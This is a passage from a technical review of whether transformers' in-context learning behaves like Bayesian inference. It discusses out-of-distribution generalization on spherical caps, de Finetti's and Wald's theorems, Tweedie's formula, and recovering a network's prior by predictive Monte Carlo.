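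This generalization also disappeared with more training, as it had in the regression experiment. In regression, larger networks lost more of this generalization on lists of $2^8$ tasks or longer, and the effect grew with the dimension of the task. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, found a similar reversal with documents that each consist of random words from one of a fixed set of topics. The error on new topics first fell and then rose as the number of training documents grew.

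### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, examined generalization beyond the source prior. Each task was a regression vector of length one in ten dimensions. The training vectors came from a cap on the sphere, containing all vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, the pole. Each training sequence used a new vector drawn uniformly from the cap, so there was no list to memorize, and this uniform distribution was the only prior used to make the data.

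They trained twelve ten-layer networks, with $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They tested each network on prompts of 50 examples, using tasks from bands 5° wide at various distances from the pole. Without noise, networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only inside the cap. Those trained on larger caps had low error in every band, including the one almost opposite the pole. With a noise variance of 1/4, this threshold rose to about 135°.

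A 120° cap covers more of a high-dimensional sphere than the angle suggests, because most of the sphere lies near its equator. In ten dimensions it covers about 94%, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. But the fraction covered can't set the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues also found the transition near 120° in three dimensions, where that cap covers only 75%.

Inside the cap, the baseline was ordinary least squares, which picks the vector that best fits the examples and has no preference for the cap. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on short prompts because they had learned where the task vector was likely to lie. On long prompts, the 15° network did worse than least squares. Networks trained on caps wider than the 120° transition performed much like least squares at every prompt length, except that their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten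 noiseless examples.

### What an exact Bayesian would do outside the cap

In *Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference*, an undated research note, Ferenc Huszár considers the case where no latent task in the prior matches the data. As the prompt grows, an exact Bayesian's posterior concentrates on the task whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The forecasts then come from that task alone, even if a mixture of tasks would forecast better.

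The note's example amounts to training on coins that land heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3 and testing on a fair coin. An equal mixture of the two would correctly forecast 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, however, each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. After 100 flips of a fair coin, a lead of ten either way is typical, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a wrong bias. Because both coins are equally far from fair, the posterior never settles on one and swings between them as the lead changes.

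A trained network need not behave like the exact Bayesian on such prompts, because they are too rare in training to affect the loss much. The probability that a sequence of 1,000 flips has exactly 500 heads is below $10^{-27}$. Huszár leaves open whether a network would do better than the exact Bayesian, match it or produce garbage.

For regression with standard Gaussian inputs, the divergence per example between the true task $w^*$ and a candidate $w$ is

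$$\frac{\lVert w^*-w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so the closest task is simply the nearest vector. Suppose an exact Bayesian has the prior for a 120° cap and receives a long prompt from a task 175° from the pole. Its estimate would settle near the rim of the cap, 55° from the truth, with an excess squared error of about 0.85. (Without noise the posterior is strictly undefined, because no task in the cap fits the data, and this is its limit as the noise shrinks.) Goddard and colleagues used the nearest task in the cap as their Bayesian benchmark, and their networks beat it outside the cap. Even caps of 45° led to some generalization beyond the rim.

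The benchmark is slightly unfair to the Bayesian predictor because a posterior mean is an average of tasks in the cap, and an average of unit vectors can lie inside the sphere, closer to the true task than any point on the rim. Correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion. For the 120° cap, the best possible average still has an excess error of about 0.25, so no prior confined to the cap can explain a low error near the opposite pole.

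### Not Bayesian, or not under that prior?

Goddard and colleagues say the networks succeed outside the cap because they fail to fit the optimal Bayesian solution. This is right if "Bayesian" refers to the prior on the cap, but the experiments don't support the stronger claim that no prior would reproduce the networks' predictions. Without noise, least squares gives the posterior mean under any rotationally symmetric prior whose support includes the task, because the examples determine part of the task vector and the symmetry makes the rest average to zero. Networks trained on large caps come close to least squares, so a Bayesian predictor with a wider prior would describe them fairly well.

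That suggests a second reading, in which the networks are Bayesian under a prior that covers more than the cap. For large caps, the training data are only weak evidence against this reading. A uniform prior on the whole sphere puts 94% of its weight on the 120° cap, so it gives any sequence at least 94% of the probability that the cap prior gives it. The two priors therefore give nearly the same predictions on typical training prompts.

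But an exact Bayesian with a wider prior should succeed fully, given a long prompt, on any task that prior covers. For a network trained on a 90° cap with a noise variance of 1/4 and tested on a task 175° from the pole, the evidence from 49 examples typically favours the true task over the nearest one in the cap by about $10^{77}$ to one. An exact Bayesian would therefore find the task even if only a minute share of its prior weight were spread over the rest of the sphere. The 90° network is still inaccurate there, so its fitted prior must have practically no weight in that region, whereas the fitted prior of the 135° network must have enough. If a network does better than a prior limited to the cap would allow but still falls short, its fitted prior must extend only part of the way, and its errors should stay low up to the edge of that prior and then rise. Goddard and colleagues did not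 look for such an edge, and they leave open which prior would reproduce their results.

The wider prior also has to cover more than the sphere. Networks trained on caps of about 45° or more solved tasks with vectors shorter than one, although every training vector had length one. A model with a uniform prior on the sphere would fail this test. Given a long noiseless prompt from a vector of length 0.5, it would settle on a unit vector, with an error of 0.25. A Gaussian prior would pass, but it also covers vectors longer than one, and the reported success is for shorter ones. In a related nonlinear problem, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that transformers fail when the experimenters rescale the targets. A prior chosen after each of these tests could fit the results, but nobody specified one beforehand that predicted them.

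### Behaviour that training leaves open

A third reading is that the networks are close to Bayesian only on prompts that are likely under the training distribution, and that their behaviour elsewhere reflects the architecture. If so, a network trained to convergence should not depart far from the cap's Bayesian predictor on typical training prompts, and two architectures trained on the same data could agree inside the support of that data and disagree outside it.

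Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analysed a case where the architecture's role is explicit. They trained on task vectors from two subspaces at right angles to each other and tested on subspaces in between, which had zero probability in training. Their model was linear attention, a simplified transformer whose prediction is linear in the average of $y_ix_i$ over the prompt. Its expected squared error depends on the tasks only through their covariance, so the error is the same for the two subspaces as for a single Gaussian with that covariance over their combined span. Kwon and colleagues proved that, with long prompts, the error falls to the noise level $\sigma^2$ everywhere in the span. For test subspaces tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error is $q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$, where $q$ is the dimension of the span.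 In experiments, GPT-2 networks showed the same pattern.

Linear attention can't represent the posterior for two separate subspaces. One could say it has a Gaussian prior over the span, but it would have the same prior after training on any other zero-mean distribution of tasks with that covariance. So in this case the "wider prior" describes what the architecture can compute.

The span does not explain the results on the sphere, because every cap in that experiment, even the 15° one, contains vectors that span all ten dimensions. Linear attention trained with long enough prompts would generalize from any of these caps, whereas the GPT-2-style networks needed a cap of about 120°. The architectural reading predicts this kind of disagreement outside the support, though the comparison is between a mathematical limit and networks trained on 50 examples per prompt.

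In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained transformers on 20-dimensional regression with all the inputs in a ten-dimensional subspace, then tested them on inputs from the other ten dimensions. Least squares solves these problems, but the transformers did badly. They also did badly when the experimenters restricted the task vectors instead of the inputs, but a Bayesian with the source prior would fail that test too.

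The result for restricted inputs is harder to explain with a prior. The task vectors covered all 20 dimensions, so a Bayesian using the prior that generated them would succeed. The training inputs revealed nothing about the ten directions they never used, so one could instead propose a prior that gives those directions no weight. A Bayesian with that prior would ignore the new part of each input. Hill and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by running least squares on only the familiar part of inputs that mixed the two subspaces, and the transformer's errors did not match those of least squares.

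But the architecture can't be the whole explanation. Goddard and colleagues found the same threshold with two, three and ten layers, while widening the cap changed the networks' behaviour far outside it. The training data evidently influence predictions on tasks they don't include, by affecting which algorithm the network learns. The loss of generalization in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* is consistent with this, since predictions on new tasks changed a great deal while the error on training tasks stayed near zero. Tong and colleagues build this into their theory by treating the predictor outside the training support as an extension that the model supplies and the pretraining distribution does not determine. Some prior may still describe that extension, but minimising the training loss gives no reason to expect one.

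## Can any behaviour be made Bayesian by choosing the prior?

If the theorist can choose the likelihood as well as the prior, there is always a prior that reproduces a network's predictions, even if the network is untrained and has random weights. If the experimenter has fixed the likelihood, many patterns of behaviour fit no prior.

### A latent task for every sequence

A network that forecasts the next symbol after every prompt also assigns a probability to every sequence, which is the product of its forecasts for each symbol in turn. For example, the probability of two heads followed by a tail is the probability it gives to heads on an empty prompt, times the probability it gives to heads after one head, times the probability it gives to tails after two heads.

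Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) that such a set of forecasts determines exactly one distribution over infinite sequences. A theorist can turn that distribution into a Bayesian model by treating the entire sequence as the latent task. The prior is then the network's distribution over sequences, and the likelihood is 1 if the prompt agrees with the latent sequence and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule removes every sequence that disagrees with the prompt and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives back the network's forecast.

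The construction works even for a rule whose predictions of a biased coin get worse with more flips. Suppose that after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, a predictor gives heads a probability of $(n-h+1)/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's formula with heads and tails swapped, so each head makes another head less likely, as in the gambler's fallacy. Over two flips, this reversed rule gives HH and TT a probability of 1/6 each, and HT and TH 1/3 each. These probabilities can serve as prior weights on four latent tasks, one for each sequence. After a first head, only HH and HT remain, with posterior weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so the posterior predictive probability of a second head is 1/3, the same as under the reversed rule.

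This prior is only a record of the rule's forecasts, so it can't conflict with any of them. Bowers and Davis's charge that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable is correct in this case.

The same problem arises in economists' models of learning. In *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) consider a coin whose bias is drawn from a uniform distribution. Its flips can be described as a mixture over biases, as a mixture over complete sequences, or as a single process with nothing latent, and all three descriptions imply the same forecasts. To single out the natural one, they add two requirements. The latent task must be learnable, meaning that after enough observations, someone who doesn't know the task forecasts almost as well as someone who does. It must also capture the pattern, meaning that for someone who knows the task, the history so far adds nothing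 to forecasts of the distant future. Only the mixture over biases meets both requirements. The mixture over sequences fails the first because an observer never learns the flips still to come, and the single process fails the second because a long run of heads permanently changes its forecasts.

They proved that such a description exists, and is essentially unique, for every process in which new observations eventually have little effect on forecasts of the distant future. A process that keeps introducing new coins, each with its own unknown bias, has no such description. The result narrows the choice of latent task without assuming that the items are independent. However, the requirements concern only the long run, and two descriptions count as equivalent if they agree about the distant future, so the result does not constrain a network's answers to prompts of 16 examples.

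### What Wald's theorem adds

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem can look like a better argument that every sensible predictor is Bayesian. It fixes the likelihood and the loss and compares predictors by their risk, the expected loss on each latent task. One predictor dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower on at least one task. A predictor is admissible if no other predictor dominates it. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) surveys the known versions of the theorem. With finitely many latent tasks, every admissible predictor is Bayesian under some prior.

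For two latent tasks, the proof represents each predictor as a point in the plane whose coordinates are its risks on the two tasks. Randomizing between two predictors gives any point on the segment between them, so the available points form a convex set. No point in this set lies below and to the left of an admissible one, so a straight line through the admissible point can separate the set from the region below and to the left. The slope of this line gives two prior weights, and under those weights no available predictor has a lower average risk than the admissible one.

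With infinitely many tasks, the theorem needs further conditions. Wald proved versions for compact sets of tasks, such as all biases from 0 to 1, together with continuity requirements. For unbounded sets, such as all regression vectors, Lawrence Brown later proved a version for squared error with Gaussian noise, in which every admissible predictor is a limit of Bayesian predictors but need not be Bayesian itself. For example, suppose a predictor sees a single noisy observation $y$ of a number $w$ and returns $y$ as its estimate. No prior gives exactly this estimate, but the estimates from Gaussian priors approach it as the prior variance grows. Duanmu and Roy remove the technical conditions by allowing priors with infinitesimal weights.

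The theorem doesn't cover arbitrary behaviour, because a predictor need not be admissible. Given an observation $y$ of $w$ with noise variance $s$, a predictor that answers $1.2y$ has a risk of $1.44s+0.04w^2$. Answering $y$ has a risk of $s$, which is lower for every $w$. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network avoids such mistakes. A limit of Bayesian predictors can also be inadmissible. Returning the observation is such a limit, and Charles Stein showed that another estimator dominates it in three or more dimensions.

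The theorem also concerns one decision made with a fixed amount of data. If it is applied separately to prompts of one, two and three examples, it might give three different priors. Admissibility at each length therefore does not establish the claim about transformers, which is that a single prior accounts for the forecasts at every length.

### Items that are independent given the task

In the coin experiments, the flips are independent once the bias is known. If $\pi$ is the prior over the bias $\theta$, any particular sequence with $h$ heads in $n$ flips has probability

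$$p(x_{1:n})=\int_0^1\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

The probability depends on the number of heads but not on the order of the flips, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that if an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, some prior over biases gives every finite sequence the probability in this formula. For items with more than two possible values, the latent task is a distribution over those values.

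For data of this kind, a predictor is Bayesian if and only if the sequences it defines are exchangeable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses this equivalence to test language models. The test relies on the martingale property, which every exchangeable predictor must satisfy.

The reversed rule fails because it gives HHT a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/8, and HTH 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, and no prior over biases can produce both numbers. Yet each of its forecasts depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, so an experimenter who shuffled the prompt would see no change in the next forecast. Fortini and Petrone state the missing condition, which is that after any prompt, a head and then a tail must be as likely as a tail and then a head. *Exchangeable Processes* shows that dependence on counts alone is enough if a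 block of flips has the same distribution wherever it starts. This property is called stationarity, and the reversed rule lacks it.

The theorem also needs the sequence to be infinite. If two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with one white and one black ball, either order has probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colours never match. Independent draws with a shared unknown bias would sometimes match, whatever the prior. De Finetti's theorem is therefore an idealization for a network that accepts only finite prompts.

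For infinite sequences, the predictor's forecasts determine the prior uniquely, so the theorist cannot choose it. The probability that the first $k$ flips are all heads is the average of $\theta^k$ under the prior, known as its $k$-th moment, and the full list of moments determines a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. For example, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11, or about 0.091, under the uniform prior, and about 0.054 under a prior with half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8. Fortini and Petrone interpret the prior more concretely as the distribution of long-run frequencies in sequences sampled from the predictor's own forecasts.

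Other experiments need other versions of the theorem. In a Markov chain the order of the states matters, but a sequence's probability may still depend only on its first state and on how often each transition occurs. Aswadi and colleagues rely on a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman, which shows that such a process is a mixture of Markov chains if every state keeps recurring. The latent task is then a table of transition probabilities.

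In regression, exchangeability constrains the prior only weakly. The exchangeable items are pairs of an input and a target, and the latent task may be any distribution over pairs, including curves with irregular noise. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is a much narrower hypothesis. A practical obstacle is that a network trained on squared error outputs one number, so it does not define a distribution over sequences. Aswadi and colleagues avoided this by dividing the range of targets into discrete values and training their networks to output a probability for each. If only the single number is available, we have to work out which prior could have produced it as a posterior mean.

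### One noisy observation

The simplest regression prompt is one example with $x=1$, so that $y=w+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with known variance $s$. For any prior $\pi$ over $w$, the marginal density of $y$, its density before anyone knows $w$, is

$$m(y)=\int\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi_0 s}}\,e^{-(y-w)^2/(2s)}\,d\pi(w),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the number 3.14159…. Differentiating with respect to $y$ multiplies the integrand by $(w-y)/s$. Dividing by $m(y)$ then turns the integral into an average over the posterior:

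$$\frac{m'(y)}{m(y)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\mid y]-y}{s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[w\mid y]=y+s\,\frac{d}{dy}\log m(y).$$

This is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, according to Efron (2011) in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*. Efron uses it to calculate how much to reduce the largest of many noisy estimates, which are probably too large. The formula needs only the marginal density, which one can estimate from the observations without knowing the prior.

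To recover a network's prior, we apply the formula in reverse. Let $g(y)$ be the network's answer to an observation $y$. If $g$ is a posterior mean, the slope of $\log m$ at each $y$ must be $(g(y)-y)/s$. These slopes determine $m$, because its total probability is 1. The density $m$ is the prior blurred by Gaussian noise, and this blurring is reversible when the noise variance is known. Each response curve $g$ therefore has at most one matching prior, and many curves have none.

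Suppose the network answers $cy$ for every $y$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The slope of $\log m$ is then $-(1-c)y/s$, which makes $m$ a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s/(1-c)$. The noise accounts for $s$ of this variance, and the prior must supply the rest:

$$\frac{s}{1-c}-s=\frac{cs}{1-c}.$$

For $c=0.8$ and $s=0.25$, the marginal variance is 1.25 and the prior variance is 1. This prior is the standard Gaussian source prior in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, for which ridge regression gives $0.8y$ for a single example with $x=1$. An answer with an added constant corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a nonzero mean.

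If $c=1$, the slope is zero everywhere, so $m$ would have to be constant over the whole line, which is impossible for a probability density. If $c$ is above 1, $m$ would grow without limit. So no proper prior (one with a total weight of 1) produces either response. The case $c=1$ is the limit of Bayesian predictors described above, and $c=1.2$ is the dominated predictor. A negative $c$ also fails, because $m$ would have to be narrower than the noise alone.

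*Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* (Diaconis and Ylvisaker, 1979) proves a form of this result for a broad class of likelihoods. Under regularity conditions, if the posterior mean is linear in the data, the prior must be the standard conjugate prior, whose posterior has the same mathematical form. For coins, the conjugate priors are the beta family, which includes the uniform distribution. Suppose a network forecasts heads with probability 2/3 after one head and 1/3 after one tail, and its forecasts are linear in the number of heads at every prompt length. Then the prior must be uniform. Linearity at a single prompt length $n$ fixes only the first $n+1$ moments of the prior.

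Concluding that the prior is Gaussian also requires answers across the range of $y$. A prior with half its weight on each of $+0.803$ and $-0.803$ gives 0.80 when $y=1$, just as the standard Gaussian does. When $y=2$, it still gives 0.80, but the Gaussian gives 1.6. Aswadi and colleagues compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which puts extra weight on coefficients at or near zero, in a two-dimensional example with a single observation. Both priors lead to the same predicted mean for a new target, but one forecast distribution has a single peak and the other has two.

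A real network's answers will be only roughly linear, but the inference still holds approximately, because a posterior mean that is close to linear implies a prior close to Gaussian (*Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise*, 2024). The inference also depends on the loss. *$L^1$ Estimation* (2023) proves that only a Gaussian prior gives a linear response under absolute error, as under squared error, but that infinitely many priors do when the loss is the absolute error raised to a power greater than 2.

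Tweedie's formula also excludes whole classes of response. Differentiating it once more gives

$$g'(y)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w\mid y)}{s}.$$

A variance can't be negative, so if a network's estimate falls anywhere as $y$ rises, no prior can produce it under this likelihood. The estimate also can't be flat over some interval and then change, because the posterior variance would be zero on the flat part. That happens only if the prior puts all its weight on one value, and then the estimate would never change.

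This rules out the one-dimensional lasso, which returns zero for every small observation and moves larger ones towards zero by a fixed amount. The lasso estimate is the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior, but a network that minimises squared error should output the posterior mean, and the lasso is not the posterior mean for any prior. In practice, an experimenter would have to measure the network's outputs precisely to tell the lasso from a posterior mean, because a prior with most of its weight at zero gives a posterior mean that is almost flat near zero.

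The objection that the Bayesian account is empty therefore holds when the likelihood can be chosen freely, but is much weaker when it is fixed. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance, at most one prior fits the response curve, so a defender of the account can't explain each new mismatch by choosing another prior.

### When the noise is unknown

An experimenter knows the noise variance in the training data, but the network may behave as if the noise had some other variance. A network that answers $cy$ then reveals only the ratio

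$$\frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{noise variance}}=\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

For $c=0.8$, the ratio of prior variance to noise variance is 4, which fits a prior variance of 1 with noise 0.25 or a prior variance of 4 with noise 1. Suppose a network trained on noise of 0.25 answered $0.9y$ where ridge regression answers $0.8y$. We could explain this equally well by saying that it learned the right noise but too wide a prior, with variance 2.25, or that it had the right prior but underestimated the noise as 1/9.

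Longer prompts don't settle the matter. After $n$ examples with $x=1$ and an average target of $\bar y$, the posterior mean for a variance ratio $R$ is

$$\frac{nR}{nR+1}\,\bar y,$$

which again depends only on the ratio. Varying the inputs doesn't help either, because the ridge formula also uses the two variances only through their ratio. What does separate them is the spread of the network's forecasts. After 16 examples, the forecast for the next target has a variance of about 0.27 if the prior variance is 1 and the noise is 0.25, and about 1.06 if both are four times larger. A network that outputs a full distribution reveals this difference, but one trained on squared error does not.

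For other priors, the trade-off can change which tasks the prior includes. With two training tasks, $w=+1$ and $w=-1$, and noise variance 0.25, the memorizing predictor outputs $\tanh(4y)$ after a single observation $y$. Noise variance 0.125 gives exactly the same curve if the prior covers three tasks, with about 49.1% of its weight on each of $+1$ and $-1$ and 1.8% on 0. An experimenter who didn't know which noise variance the network was using could not tell from these outputs whether its prior included a task at 0. A second observation distinguishes the two priors. After two observations of 0.5, the estimate is 0.999 with two tasks and 0.965 with three.

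## How is a prior recovered from a trained model, and how far can the result be trusted?

For a coin, exact forecasts after sequences of every length determine the prior uniquely. But a network accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, and most tests use much shorter ones, so the practical question is how much of the prior its forecasts on those prompts determine.

### What short prompts leave open

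Suppose an experimenter knows a network's forecasts exactly, but only for coin sequences of up to $n$ flips. The forecasts determine the probability of each sequence. For $n$ flips with $h$ heads, that probability is the average of $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$ under the prior, where $\theta$ is the coin's probability of heads. Expanding the product gives powers of $\theta$ no higher than $n$, so the forecasts determine only the first $n$ moments of the prior.

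Compare the uniform prior with a prior that puts half its weight on each of 0.211 and 0.789 (exactly, $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$).

| Prior | 1st moment | 2nd moment | 3rd moment | 4th moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Half on 0.211, half on 0.789 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/36 |

A forecast after up to two flips depends only on the probabilities of sequences of up to three flips, which are determined by the prior's first three moments. The two priors share these moments, so they give the same forecasts for every prompt of up to two flips. After three heads, the forecast probability of heads is the fourth moment divided by the third, which is 0.800 for the uniform prior and 0.778 for the two-point prior. The gap is wider after two heads and a tail, at 0.600 and 0.667.

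One of these priors covers every bias and the other only two, so forecasts on very short prompts can't show whether a prior is continuous or a list. A longer list can match the continuous prior on longer prompts. Gaussian quadrature, a classical method for replacing an integral with a weighted sum, gives $k$ biases and weights whose first $2k-1$ moments match those of the uniform prior. With three biases (0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, weighted 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18), the forecasts agree on every prompt of up to four flips. After three heads and two tails, the probability of heads is 0.550 under the list and 0.571 under the uniform prior. Eight biases are enough to match every forecast on prompts of up to 14 flips. Eight coins drawn at random for a training set would not have these exact values, so an experimenter could still distinguish that particular list from the uniform prior they came from. But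 a prior fitted to short prompts could be badly wrong about whether the network has a list at all.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) examines how accurately the distribution of many coins' biases can be recovered from $t$ flips of each coin. The paper measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that weight must move to turn one distribution into another. For every $t$, some pairs of distributions share their first $t$ moments but are at least $1/(2t)$ apart. With enough coins, the paper's method recovers the distribution to within about $\pi/t$. These bounds are 0.03 and 0.2 for 16 flips, and 0.001 and 0.006 for 500. The remaining ambiguity matters for prompts of a dozen items, but for a network that reads hundreds of flips it affects only the fine detail of the prior.

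### Why point predictions are a weak comparison

The regression experiments compared single numbers, which discards more information. The two-dimensional example from Aswadi and colleagues, mentioned above, shows what can be lost. The prompt contains one example with input $(1,1)$ and target 1, so it shows only that the two coefficients add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a ridge along the line $w_1+w_2=1$, centred at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Under the spike-and-slab prior, the posterior is concentrated near $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but its mean is also $(0.5,0.5)$.

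For a new input $(1,-1)$, the target is $w_1-w_2$ plus noise. The mean prediction is exactly 0 under both posteriors, although the spike-and-slab forecast has a peak on each side of 0. The mean predictions also agree for every other new input, because they depend only on the posterior mean of $w$, which is the same for both.

The two priors agree here because both treat the two coefficients alike, and when the noise is small, every such prior has the same posterior mean after this prompt. The agreement would usually disappear after a second example, and in one dimension a complete response curve identifies the prior, by Tweedie's formula. Point predictions can therefore still help distinguish priors. But because two quite different priors can agree perfectly on a particular prompt, a comparison averaged over a modest set of prompts may understate the difference between them.

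Even the full forecast for one item can be the same under two different priors. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. In both cases, the probability of heads on the first flip is 0.5. The forecasts for several flips together are very different, because the fair coin can give a mixture of heads and tails, while the other coin gives all heads or all tails.

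### Letting the model continue the sequence

Predictive Monte Carlo uses this difference. The procedure needs nothing from the network except its forecasts:

1. Give the network an empty prompt and draw an item at random from its forecast.
2. Append that item to the prompt, draw the next one, and continue for $N$ items.
3. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads.
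4. Repeat many times and plot the estimates as a histogram, which approximates the network's prior.

If the network's sequences of coin flips are exchangeable, then by de Finetti's theorem, generating one is equivalent to drawing a bias from a prior and flipping a coin with that bias. The share of heads in a long sequence approaches the bias, so generating many long sequences from an empty prompt gives approximate samples from the network's prior. Starting from a non-empty prompt gives samples from its posterior instead.

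Aswadi and colleagues use the technique to interpret trained transformers and credit it to Fortini and Petrone. Ye and Namkoong (2024) had described essentially the same procedure in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*. They call their observation "tautological" and attribute it to de Finetti.

Aswadi and colleagues first tested the method on a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. The histogram was close to the uniform prior when the prompt was empty, and close to the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18, when the prompt contained 5 heads in 32 flips. They conclude that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and that comparing predictions could not establish either claim.

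That contrast is too strong, because every continuation is built from the network's next-item forecasts, and the method can't extract anything those forecasts don't already contain. Its practical advantages are that it uses whole forecast distributions instead of means, does so on hundreds of successive prompts, and produces a histogram without anyone having to propose candidate priors beforehand.

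A finite continuation blurs the histogram. The share of heads in 450 flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of about 0.024, so a prior with all its weight on one bias would appear as a narrow bump. The blur can be seriously misleading when continuations are short. Tian and colleagues give the extreme case of a large set of coins flipped twice each, in which HH, HT, TH and TT each occur a quarter of the time. Nearly all the coins must be fair, because any real variation in bias would make HH and TT more common. Yet a histogram of the shares of heads has a quarter of its weight at 0, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 1.

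*Learning Populations of Parameters* puts the error of such a plain histogram at about $1/\sqrt t$ for $t$ flips per coin. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) adds a term of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ coins. Because the terms add, generating more continuations doesn't compensate for short ones. Fitting a distribution to the estimated moments reduces the error to about $1/t$, but the number of coins needed for that guarantee grows exponentially with $t$. The plain histogram is therefore a reasonable choice for continuations of several hundred flips.

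### Urns, regression and Markov chains

In July 2026, Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of task for which the memorizing and generalizing posteriors are both known. They trained a separate two-layer network for each kind of task at each level of task diversity.

| | Urns | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent task | Proportions of 12 colours | Vector of 8 coefficients | Transition table for 10 states |
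| Number of training tasks | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
| Prompt for the posterior | 16 draws | 8 examples | 8 states |
| Generated continuation | 239 draws | 56 examples | 400 states |
| Estimate of the task | Colour frequencies | Least squares | Smoothed transition frequencies |

The experimenters changed the procedure for regression because the network predicts targets but not inputs. At each step, they drew a new input from a standard Gaussian and then drew the target from the network's predicted distribution.

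At low task diversity (eight tasks for urns and regression, four for Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the training-task prior in all three cases. On prompts from training tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing predictor's. This is direct evidence that networks trained on a short list of tasks behave as if that list were their prior, and it doesn't depend on choosing between two reference predictions.

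The experiment's resolution is limited, though, because least squares on 56 examples with a noise variance of 0.25 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.07 in each coefficient. A network with an exact list of eight vectors and a network with a slightly blurred list would give nearly the same histogram, so the experiment can't rule out narrow blobs like those Raventós and colleagues considered.

The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a transition table has 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for an urn, while the two networks are about the same size. The estimator may also loosen the match. It adds one to every transition count, and a 400-step continuation visits each of the ten states about 40 times on average. For a state with 40 visits, the ten added counts pull the estimated probabilities a fifth of the way towards equality, even if the network's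 behaviour is perfect.

As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved away from the memorizing posterior and towards the generalizing one. This happened in all three families, on prompts from both training tasks and new tasks. The recovered prior was less informative when there were many training tasks, where the two reference priors are hard to tell apart.

In the urn experiment, the shift appeared in the posterior but not in the network's forecasts over the 16 draws of the prompt. Aswadi and colleagues explain this difference by saying that the network is closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. If the network changed priors partway through, no single prior would describe it, because under a single prior the forecast after 16 draws must equal the mean of the posterior at that point. The difference could also arise under a single prior, since two posteriors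 can have similar means but different spreads, and the forecast for one draw depends only on the mean. Comparing the network's forecast with the mean of its own recovered posterior would help to distinguish these explanations.

The method also reproduced the temporary generalization that earlier experiments had found by comparing predictions, so those comparisons were not misleading on this point. With 32 training tasks for urns and regression, and eight for Markov chains, the model's posterior first approached the generalizing one during training and later moved to the memorizing one.

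### The prompts that matched neither prior

The method gave no clear answer when Aswadi and colleagues took the regression network trained on eight tasks and prompted it with eight examples from a new task. The recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the generalizing one.

They offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. The network may really depart from both posteriors on such prompts, which would not be surprising, since the training loss barely constrains forecasts on prompts so unlike the training data. Or the network's sequences may violate the method's assumptions, in which case the estimates are not draws from a posterior.

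The length of the continuation may also have contributed. The experimenters applied least squares to the completed sequence, which contains the eight examples from the prompt as well as the 56 generated ones. Suppose the network were a perfect memorizing predictor. It would settle on the nearest training vector, $w_{\text{list}}$, and generate all 56 examples from it, while the prompt came from a different vector, $w_{\text{new}}$. The estimate would then be approximately

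$$\frac{8\,w_{\text{new}}+56\,w_{\text{list}}}{64}=w_{\text{list}}+\frac{w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{list}}}{8}.$$

The nearest of eight random vectors in eight dimensions is typically a little under 3 units from a new one, so the estimates would miss the memorizing posterior by about a third of a unit, which is more than their random error. This displacement disappears as the continuation grows, but 56 examples are not enough to remove it.

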